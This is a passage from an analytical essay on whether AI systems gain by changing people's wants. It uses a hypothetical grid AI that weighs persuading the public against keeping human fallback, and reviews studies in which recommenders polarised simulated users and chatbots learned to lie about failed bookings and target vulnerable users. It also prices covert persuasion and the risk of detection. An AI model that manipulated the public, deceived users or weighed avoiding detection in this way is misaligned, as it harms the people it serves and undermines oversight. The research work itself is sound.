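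Researchers have tested how AI agents cope with such limits, mostly in games. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced an environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid doing tasks for reward. Simple patterns can develop into chaos, and the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it, because no cell next to the agent can come to life or die, as Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains. Side effects are therefore easy to cause and hard to list in advance. According to *SafeLife 1.0*, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals, needed more research before anyone could use it in environments this large and changeable.

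Six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested it on four SafeLife tasks. The earlier puzzles had a few fixed levels, each with one possible side effect that happened immediately. SafeLife generates its levels at random, with many chances to do damage and effects that spread over time. Using a single auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with what Turner and his co-authors call "modest overhead".

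These results are encouraging but cover only the easier case. The agent could evidently do its job without most of the damage, so the penalty mainly pushed it towards a more careful route. The experiments provide little evidence about tasks where the agent earns its reward by doing the damage. A stricter penalty can also leave the agent with no reward at all, as it did in the earlier puzzles.

These results are also old, from 2019 and 2020, and come from small agents trained to play one game. More recent work has focused on designing better penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, for example, uses a self-adjusting penalty, and the performance lost should depend on how many bad outcomes the operators will tolerate. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes its measure of what people can attain as a hybrid of the two older methods, relative reachability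 and attainable utility preservation. It analyses simple models and leaves tests in large environments with real people for later. Nobody seems to have measured how much a reversibility rule would reduce a modern AI agent's performance on economically valuable work.

### Where reversibility is cheap and where it is expensive

Software is probably the cheapest thing to keep reversible. A company that updates a program can keep the previous version for the price of some storage, and can often switch back within minutes. The grid AI's owners could do the same with the AI. But going back to an earlier version of a system doesn't undo the system's actions. Restoring last year's version of the grid AI would not reopen the power stations that this year's version had closed.

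Physical changes usually cost more to undo, though some are harder to reverse than others. The OECD notes that a cleared forest may grow back and look much like the old one, but with a different ecology. Spending on equipment with only one use is harder to reverse, because the owner can't easily recover the money by using the equipment elsewhere. A country could turn offices back into control rooms if it kept the building and the cables. If it had sold the site and torn out the manual switches, it would have to build a new control system.

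Skills need continuous spending because people forget and retire. Joly records that even the French plan to postpone Cigéo, which cancelled the investment in the repository, kept a budget for maintaining expertise. For the grid's fallback, operators are probably harder to keep ready than control rooms, because an operator who has not practised for ten years may be of little use in a blackout, while an empty control room can go that long between inspections.

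Competition can make even a short delay expensive. In the grid example, waiting was worth €76 million and rebuilding now €70 million. Suppose a neighbouring country rebuilds immediately and wins the export contracts, so that rebuilding in the second period brings only €40 million. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = €64 million, and the country does better to rebuild now, even though it has learned nothing about the AI's reliability. France can take a century over Cigéo partly because no one is competing to bury its waste first. Countries that share an electricity market could remove much of this pressure by adopting the same reversibility mandate, since none of them could then win contracts by refusing to wait.

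## When would changing people's wants cost less than keeping the alternatives?

Keeping the alternatives available takes resources every year, while changing what people want may take resources mostly at the start. Which option takes fewer resources overall therefore depends partly on how far ahead the AI plans.

### A score that depends on the person

AI designers usually assume that a person's wants stay fixed, and train the AI to score well by that fixed standard. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption in the paper that introduces Alice and Bob. Their model has a separate scoring rule for each state of mind a person might be in, and the AI's actions can change the person's state of mind as well as the world. One possible objective is *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the person's wants at that step and adds up the scores. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender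 systems for long-term engagement optimizes something close to this, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

In Bob's case, where the first act of influence scores −100 and each later one +100, the total after H steps is:

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The AI also has to consider how many points it would get by leaving Bob alone. In a second example with the same mathematics, Carroll and colleagues assign 10 points a step to doing nothing. With that figure, leaving Bob alone is better over two steps, by 20 points to 0, but converting him is better if the AI plans further ahead, by 100 points to 30 over three steps.

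In the second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she hates at first but appreciates once she gets going. Many people who would object to Bob's conversion would approve of this nudge, although the numbers are the same in both examples. We can therefore use the numbers to predict when an AI would gain by influencing someone, but not to judge whether anyone should welcome that influence.

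Scoring everything by the wants the person had at the start protects Bob but fails for Derek. He wants above all to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. An AI scored on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in which wants count. Each either rewards some influence that people might object to or is so restrictive that the AI often can't act.

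### Long and short horizons

The number of steps an AI takes into account is its *horizon*. Carroll and colleagues prove that a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive under the following conditions. The model has a finite number of states, and each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. The person has two possible sets of wants. Only a particular action by the AI can move him from the first to the second, and he can never go back. The AI must also be able to earn a higher average score per step after the change than it could without it. The AI makes the change once and benefits at every later step, so over a long enough horizon the benefit exceeds any score it loses at the start.

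Bob's case does not meet these conditions because he can revert, but the AI earns points by keeping him converted. Public opinion about the grid could also revert, but the AI would probably lose something each time it had to change it again, so a long horizon might not be enough.

Making AI systems short-sighted would rule out some influence, but not all of it. An AI trained to look two steps ahead cannot learn a plan that needs five, but it can still learn to influence people in ways that raise its score immediately. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a website can show its users either news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher today but leaves users disillusioned, which lowers later scores. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

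A longer horizon might make it worthwhile to get users addicted, which takes more time. Some influence is worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed case, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A campaign that the public gradually tired of might follow this pattern.

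*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that keeps the horizon at one step but rewards each action by how good an overseer thinks it will be in the long term. Under this method, the grid AI would get no extra reward if a slanted report led parliament to cut the drills five years later. It could still get more reward at the time by slanting the report to impress the overseer.

### A break-even formula

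The grid AI's choice can be put in money, as long as its objective charges it for every dollar spent on either path. The calculation below is an illustration, and its inputs come from different experiments or are simply assumed. It compares:

upkeep = R × T

shaping = N × s × c × (1 + d × T) + P × L

Keeping human operation available costs R a year for T years. To change what people want instead, the AI has to run a campaign that persuades a share s of a country's N people, at a cost of c each. Every year a share d of those persuaded lapse, and the AI persuades them again at the same cost. P is the chance that someone detects the campaign during the T years, and L is the loss to the AI if that happens.

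Suppose upkeep costs $2 billion a year for 20 years, and the AI has to move 30% of 50 million people. For c, we can use the $74 that Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated for persuading one American voter by chatbot. For d, we can use 0.85, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that about 85% of an AI's effect on British people's attitudes had disappeared after a median of ten months. Leaving out detection for now, the costs are:

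- upkeep: 20 × $2 billion = $40 billion
- first campaign: 50 million × 0.3 × $74 = $1.11 billion
- first campaign and renewals: $1.11 billion × (1 + 0.85 × 20) = about $20 billion

Shaping people's wants costs $20 billion, half as much as upkeep of the alternatives. The first campaign costs less than seven months of upkeep, and almost all the rest of the money goes on repeat campaigns that each persuade the same number of people.

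Suppose there is a 5% chance of detection each year. The chance of detection at some point in 20 years is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Shaping saves the AI $20 billion, so it becomes the more expensive path once L exceeds $20 billion ÷ 0.64, or about $31 billion. If the yearly chance were only 1%, L would have to exceed about $110 billion. These are large sums for a fine, but the country might replace the AI instead. The AI would then lose everything it could have scored afterwards, and it might value that more than the cost of either path.

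If upkeep cost only $0.5 billion a year, or $10 billion over the 20 years, keeping the alternatives would be cheaper even if nobody could ever detect the campaign.

### Which inputs decide the answer?

Dividing both sides by T gives a simpler test. Without detection, shaping is cheaper when:

R > N × s × c × (d + 1/T)

For the grid, the threshold on the right-hand side is about $1 billion a year, and it never falls below $0.94 billion, however long the planning horizon T. The grid differs here from the cases covered by Carroll and colleagues' proof. If nobody lapsed, the threshold would approach zero as T grew, and a sufficiently far-sighted AI would always prefer shaping. When people lapse and the AI has to pay to persuade them again, cheap upkeep can remain the better choice however far ahead the AI plans.

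The table changes one input at a time and leaves out detection. The totals are in billions of dollars.

| Change | Upkeep | Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 |
| Upkeep costs $0.5 billion a year | 10 | 20 |
| Persuading one person costs $148 | 40 | 40 |
| The AI must move 60% of people | 40 | 40 |
| The AI must move only 5% of people | 40 | 3.3 |
| Everyone lapses each year | 40 | 23 |
| Nobody lapses | 40 | 1.1 |
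| The period is 100 years | 200 | 95 |

Shaping is no longer cheaper if either the price of persuasion or the number of people to move doubles. When upkeep costs $2 billion a year, the lapse rate doesn't change which option is cheaper. When upkeep costs $0.5 billion, shaping is cheaper only if fewer than 40% of people lapse each year.

The calculation ignores discounting. Including it would not change the comparison much, because both paths spread most of their cost over the whole period and would shrink by similar proportions. At a rate of 4.5%, upkeep costs about $26 billion and shaping about $13 billion.

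The share of people whose wants the AI must change depends on its mandate. A demand-weighted measure may set no particular target, because each person who loses interest in the alternatives counts. Under a consent rule, the AI might need to sway only the few per cent of voters who would tip a referendum. Swaying 5% of people for a single vote would cost $185 million, about a month of upkeep at $2 billion a year.

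### Problems with the price of persuasion

The $74 figure already includes some fading, so the formula counts that fading twice. Chen, Kalla and colleagues divided the cost of a conversation, $3.68, by its effect a month later, about 5 percentage points. Using the immediate effect, about 13 points, would lower the figure to about $28 and the cost of shaping to $7.6 billion over 20 years. That is less than the $10 billion for cheap upkeep, so this correction alone reverses the result in the case where upkeep had seemed clearly cheaper.

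However, persuasion may fade too quickly for the AI to renew it only once a year. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of a chatbot's immediate effect remained after one month, so an AI that had to keep demand low all year might need to renew its campaign every month. If 60% of people lapsed each month and the price were $28, shaping would cost about $62 billion, well above even the more expensive upkeep. That estimate is probably too high, because people who still agree after a month seem to lapse more slowly.

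The formula also assumes that the price of persuading each person stays the same however many people the AI persuades. If each conversation has an effect of 5 percentage points, moving 30% of the country would take about six conversations per inhabitant, and the sixth would have to work as well as the first. But the easiest people to persuade would probably change their minds early, and the rest would be harder to persuade.

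An existing audience could instead lower the price. Only about 5 cents of the $3.68 went on running the chatbot, and the rest paid for advertisements to attract people. If the grid AI already talked to customers about their bills, it might avoid the advertising cost. At 5 cents per conversation, the price per person would fall to about $1, and 20 years of shaping would cost $270 million. Upkeep would then have to cost less than about $14 million a year to compete. This optimistically assumes that people ring about their bills roughly five times a year and are willing to discuss the future of the grid when they do. Still, giving the AI a job that involves talking to the public could matter more than any improvement in its arguments.

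The $74 figure comes from conversations in which the chatbot argued openly for a policy, but the detection term makes most sense if the AI hides its aim. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that one open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. If the eight weeks cost the AI as much as that one conversation, the price per person would be about $740 and shaping would cost about $200 billion. An AI may therefore have to pay much more to keep its persuasion hidden.

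### When does the upkeep stop?

The formula assumes that upkeep ends as soon as the AI has moved enough people, and that the AI must then keep persuading them for the full 20 years. In practice, Parliament might take years to repeal the law, and until then the AI would have to pay for both upkeep and persuasion. After the repeal, the AI could stop both.

Suppose upkeep costs $0.5 billion a year and parliament repeals the law after two years. By then the AI has spent $3 billion on persuasion and $1 billion on upkeep, and it spends nothing more. Keeping human operation available for 20 years would cost $10 billion, compared with this $4 billion total. Changing people's wants remains cheaper if the repeal comes within about six years.

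A law requiring the country to keep the control rooms and retrain operators for ten years after any repeal would reduce the saving and give people time to change their minds.

### Would a more capable AI find shaping cheaper?

Newer models seem to be more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments behind the $74 figure, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer chatbots raised support for a policy on college fees for immigrants by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. If the lasting effect of a conversation grew by the same proportion, the price per person would fall from $74 to about $49. Shaping would then be cheaper whenever upkeep cost more than about $0.66 billion a year.

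Further improvements in AI might do less than earlier ones to make changing people's wants easier. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded people better than expert humans largely because they supplied more information. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than coached elite debaters. An AI can already write faster than people can read, so more speed may help little. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that persuasive skill does not guarantee access to an audience.

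Greater capability also increases the cost of upkeep in some ways. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that chooses how much work to leave to an AI and how much to give to less productive workers. It distinguishes the AI's capability, meaning the quality of its output when it works, from its reliability, meaning how often it works. When the AI is more capable, the firm gives up more output by having people do the task, but their skills fade without practice. The paper cites a study in which experienced doctors' rate of finding growths during unassisted colonoscopies fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had routinely used AI.

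Greater reliability can also make skills harder to maintain. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models workers who learn from cases in which the AI fails and forget when they leave cases to the AI. The smallest share of cases they must work on to keep their skills is:

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

Here φ is how fast people learn, γ is how fast they forget, and π is the chance that the AI fails. If people learn ten times as fast as they forget and the AI fails in one case in ten, they must work on half of all cases. If it fails in one case in a hundred, they must work on 91%. For the grid, having people work on 91% of cases would give up most of the benefit of having an AI, so upkeep could cost far more than $2 billion a year.

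The result depends heavily on how people learn. *The Institutional Window* also considers workers who gain skill by checking the AI's correct work. If this teaches them half as much as handling a failure, the required share falls from 91% to about 17%. Simulated blackouts could also help, because operators could practice without waiting for a real failure. A capable AI could lower R as well as c by designing these exercises, maintaining the spare control rooms and finding cheaper ways to keep manual switches working.

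If there is no chance of detection, which option is cheaper depends only on the ratio between the two costs. Halving both R and c would still leave shaping at half the cost of upkeep, but the saving would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion. So with the same 5% yearly chance of detection, a loss of about $16 billion would make upkeep cheaper, down from $31 billion.

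## Have AI systems in training learned to change their users?

Whether it is easier to change what people want than to keep their choices reversible matters only if an AI can find the easier option. Nobody is likely to instruct a grid AI to talk the public out of wanting human operators, so it would have to learn this in training, by trying things and scoring better when they worked. In simulations, recommenders and chatbots have learned strategies like this several times. There is less evidence from real people, and most of it concerns flattery.

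*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains why a system may not act on an incentive to change its users. The incentive is *present* if changing users would raise the system's score. Training *reveals* the incentive if the system would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and experience. The system *pursues* the incentive only if it changes users to score better. A calculation like the one for the grid can show only that an incentive is present.

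### Short-sighted systems that changed users anyway

Krueger and colleagues simulated a website that shows articles to different types of user. The recommender scored well by predicting what people would click. Each article made its readers more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender could raise its score by learning people's tastes, by strengthening those tastes, or by driving away users who were hard to predict.

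Each recommender learned only from its latest predictions, so training should not have rewarded it for any later benefit from changing users. The researchers then trained 20 recommenders side by side and, every ten steps, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training, but users' interests also shifted sooner and further. This is probably because a recommender whose users had become predictable scored well in the next comparison and was less likely to be replaced. The extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy. Below that, users changed less with copying than with ordinary training.

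The same thing could happen to the grid AI even if no one trained it to plan ahead. Suppose its owners train each version on each day's results, but every January they keep the version with the best record. That might be a version that happened to make the public less interested in drills, and the owners would keep it without knowing why it did well.

Removing the copying does not always solve the problem. In a simpler test, a program could give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the program's standard learning method to ignore future rewards, but in three of five runs the program still gave up the half point 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it credited the gain from the previous sacrifice to the current one.

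The main weakness of the website simulation is that its users were bound to change, because every article increased their interest in its topic. The simulation therefore shows that a training method can speed up a change that would have happened anyway. Part of the result also doesn't apply to a country, because a grid AI can't drive away the citizens who disagree with it.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the recommenders among copies of the website, so that no recommender benefited from the users it had changed. This worked in the simpler tests but failed on the website. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) later found that rotation slowed the change at first but made the recommenders more accurate, and users ended up changing more.

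Farquhar and colleagues' own remedy is to give the AI no credit for any benefit that comes through a change in the user's mind. They illustrate it with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. Under the remedy, each action is scored as if the person stayed where he was, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. But if he falls in by accident, the agent will use the short one. A grid AI trained this way would not campaign against the drills, but it might drop them if voters lost interest for some other reason and the law allowed it.

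On Krueger's simulated website, the remedy caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. It reduced the change in users' interests but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed users' interests, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing each user the same topics.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn that removing the incentive is safe only if people's wants are *stable*, meaning that an AI with no reason to change them is unlikely to do harm by accident. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically when influences push them in different directions. This argument is less reassuring if the grid AI writes most of what people read about the grid.

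### Giving up clicks now to get more later

A system that does plan ahead can give up some reward while it changes someone. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender to make 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. Their simulated "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Showing this user right-wing articles made later clicks on left-wing ones more likely, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies suggesting that people can become more polarised when they see a lot of content from the other side.

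With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, for the second quarter, and mostly left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave the centrist what he already liked. It also used this strategy on partisan users who were not in its training.

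By our estimate, the recommender lost 8 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2.4 clicks by showing eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones. If those articles raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the limit of 0.75, the last 15 articles would bring 15 × (0.75 − 0.4) = 5.25 extra clicks. The recommender would gain about 3 clicks on top of the 12 it could expect from showing him only left-wing articles.

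Polarising users seems to have given the recommender only a small advantage. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a simple rule that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever had done best. The rule earned a similar reward. It must have polarised some users by accident, so we can't tell from the comparison exactly how much the recommender gained by polarising them deliberately. Still, the recommender learned to polarise users each time the researchers retrained it, which suggests that an AI might learn to influence people even when it gains very little from it.

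A designer could try to make influence less rewarding. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022) simulated users whose tastes changed with what they expected to see. As in Russell's argument, some tastes made users more predictable and therefore easier to engage. To penalise influence, the researchers rewarded some recommenders equally for satisfying users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives each system's score by all three standards.

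| System | Current wants | Initial wants | Wants after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted system's choices suited its users' changed preferences, but the same users would have found those choices worthless when they started. The penalty corrected most of this, but it also reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by about 30%. The researchers describe this engagement as "slightly lower", though a company that sells advertising might disagree. The short-sighted system lost no engagement, but it improved less by the other two standards.

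Real companies can't observe what people want, so the researchers also trained a model to infer it from 7,500 simulated browsing histories. A penalised system trained with this model did nearly as well as one trained on the simulated users. But the model overestimated how well the unpenalised far-sighted system served users' initial wants, scoring it 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. An auditor using the model would have ranked the systems correctly but underestimated how much the worst one had changed people.

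Carroll and his co-authors acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a far-sighted system would act on its incentive. Their penalty would also be harder to apply to the grid. A website can show some visitors random articles to learn how tastes develop without its recommender, but a country has no comparison group of people who have never dealt with the grid AI.

### Chatbots that learn what earns a thumbs-up

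Recommenders can only choose from existing items, whereas a chatbot can write whatever works on a particular user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations and trained the chatbot towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst-rated ones. At first it almost always behaved well, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs, agreeing with extreme political views and playing down the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful.

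The booking test most closely resembles the grid AI's choice. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to make the user doubt the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in such weather. When the researchers used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to reduce demand for something it couldn't supply by discouraging people from booking. The chatbot couldn't repair the tool, so the test doesn't show what a chatbot would do if supplying the ticket were possible but expensive.

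In one version of the therapy test, only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change. This kind of targeting matters most for a consent rule, where influencing a few per cent of voters may be enough to change the result.

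Adding safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's test scores, which made the remaining problem harder to notice. Larger models learned similar behaviour. Williams and colleagues also tried planning horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in the behaviour compared with one or two steps, though they suspect their training method was too unstable to take advantage of the longer horizons.

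Most of these tests did not measure a change in what people wanted. The drug user already wanted drugs, and the traveller with a false booking had a false belief. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, extended the method to models competing for simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models won more sales, votes and engagement, and also became more deceptive. These results also show models winning people over, but the voters may have wanted the same policies as before.

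Ratings, like votes, can also misrepresent what people want. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that often mentions "AI" in its good answers but not in its poor ones. Raters choose the good answers, and training then rewards the chatbot for mentioning AI, because a rating shows which answer people preferred but not why. A public consultation on the grid would have the same weakness if the plan without human operators were always better written.

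### How realistic are the simulated users?

All of these experiments needed users who could change, so the researchers built them that way. A different assumption about users can reverse the result. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) describes opinions on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). If someone starts at x and always clicks on recommendations at u, her opinion eventually settles at:

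η × x + (1 − η) × u

η is the share of the user's original opinion that remains. If η is 0.4, someone who starts firmly against a proposal (−1) and sees only articles in favour (1) would end up mildly in favour (0.2). If she instead gradually reduces her use of the site, her opinion returns to −1. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which people say they choose strategically what to consume, which suggests that the user who always clicks is more passive than real people are.

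Language models that play users don't always behave like real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared chatbots' conversations with real people to their conversations with simulated users. Real people flattered less than the chatbots did, while simulated users flattered more. Flattery from either side encouraged flattery from the other in the human conversations, but in the simulated ones, chatbots became less flattering when the user flattered more. Simulated users may therefore exaggerate how readily people agree with a chatbot and fail to show how people and chatbots can encourage each other's flattery.

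Developers are training recommenders on simulated people. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests recommenders over ten turns with a model that predicts how a user would react. The paper calls this model a useful stand-in for a reward but "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior". A recommender could learn to exploit the model's mistakes, and a strategy that changed the simulated users might not change real ones.

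*HorizonBench* (2026) recorded how 160 people's preferences changed around planned life events over 13 weeks, which could help researchers build more realistic simulated users. It also tested 25 leading models on simulated histories and found that they tended to choose preferences the user had since dropped. A model that can't track what someone wants would presumably struggle to plan a gradual change in it, but it may not need a plan. The recommender that polarised its users saw only counts of recommendations and clicks, and learned by trial and error.

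### What has happened with real users?

Sceptics argue that no one has shown that real recommenders have learned to change people. The researchers who ran the simulations largely agree. Carroll and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that the extent of unwanted influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their own simulation highly abstracted. Field experiments on social media can test whether a feed affects people, but it may do so only as a side effect of showing them what they like.

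Kasirzadeh and Evans propose that a recommender exploits its influence if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone. Researchers can simulate that world, but a company can't find real users whom nothing influences. Commercial measures of success don't show whether a recommender exploits its influence either. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) reports that a recommender trained to maximise rewards over a whole session achieved better long-term results than one trained more simply. It could have done so by serving people's tastes or by changing them. As *Constructive Alignment* argues, a system can satisfy the preferences people express after having shaped those preferences.

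There is stronger evidence that people reward an AI for agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. Participants who discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more. Training a system on users' approval would therefore reward flattery, which would change their attitudes as a side effect.

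*Position* (2026) points to OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that training for short-term approval can go wrong outside the laboratory. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and co-authors, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

However, flattery in a finished chatbot is weak evidence that it learned to influence its users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that most of the flattery comes from earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and imitate example answers, before anyone trains it on preferences. If so, chatbots flatter partly because they learned from text in which people flatter each other.

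Training an AI for engagement might well strengthen this behaviour, whatever its origin. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied real conversations, some from people who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The romantic message may not be the cause, since people who are already absorbed may both be more romantic and talk for longer. But training that rewards long conversations could reinforce the behaviour in either case.

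### Whose wants should the AI serve?

The remedies so far limit the ways an AI can gain by changing people. A more ambitious remedy is to choose an objective that handles changing wants correctly from the start. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate objectives in the paper that introduces Alice and Bob.

| Objective | How it judges the AI | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's wants at each moment | Rewards converting Bob if the AI looks at least three steps ahead |
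| Final | By the wants the person ends up with | Rewards converting Bob even over a single step |
| Initial | By the wants the person started with | Can hold people to old wants, or make them miserable |
| Natural shifts | By the wants the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | By current wants, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | Often allows only inaction |
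| Myopic | By the immediate reward alone | Still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged | By one set of wants that someone has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push people away from those wants |
| Unambiguous improvement | By whether every set of wants the person could have would rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Judging by what Bob wants at the start protects him only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts out believing them, the AI will keep him a believer, even if he later has doubts. Asking him again each year what he wants may not help, because the AI will have kept his beliefs the same.

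Judging an AI by what the person wants at the end is the most permissive standard, since the AI can ignore every objection the person had along the way. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this standard, because raters judge a response after reading it, so a chatbot can get a higher rating by persuading them that the response was good.

The last objective in the table is the most cautious. It would forbid the AI in the grid example from using slanted reports to persuade voters to give up the drills, because the public that passed the law would prefer an AI that did nothing. For the same reason, it could also forbid an accurate report that persuaded voters the drills were a waste of money.

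## How far can an AI move people, for how long and at what price?

To win openly with an accurate report that argues against the drills, the grid AI would have to find readers, change their minds and keep them changed until parliament voted. Researchers know most about changing minds, because they can pay people to talk to a chatbot. They know less about how long the change lasts, and least about how many people would listen without being paid.

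### Changing minds in one conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a control group that chatted about something non-political, and didn't tell anyone whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

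The AI beat every group of human persuaders, even the elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a £1,000 prize.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
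| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at each point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be chance. The AI lost its lead over them only under the limits on speed and length described earlier. Under those limits, its response time rose from under a second to a minute and a half, its replies shrank from about 294 words to about 55, and its checkable claims fell from 37 per conversation to about 12.

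The grid AI might face a similar limit if it talked to customers by phone. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and few people who called about a bill would listen that long. It would probably do better in a text chat.

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

### What makes a model persuasive?

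An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. Training a bigger model with ten times the computing power would add about 1.6 points of persuasion, by the study's estimate. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by more, 3.5 points, because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

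The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. This made a small open model that anyone can download about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. So neither the grid AI nor an AI working for the engineers' union would need to be the most capable system in the country to argue well.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better, raising the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Deep canvassing, a long, sympathetic conversation that has worked for door-to-door campaigners, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive.

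The advice to use facts may not apply to every model. When Chen and colleagues compared newer models, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20 percentage points to 11. Across both kinds of instruction combined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, about 19 points, and Grok 4 had the smallest, about 12. These models date from 2025, and the researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation.

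It is unclear whether conversation persuades people better than a written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that talking to a chatbot was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. But Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports on research in which neither dialogue nor customised messages beat a single basic argument. If that result holds more widely, the grid AI could persuade people just as well by printing a basic argument on their bills.

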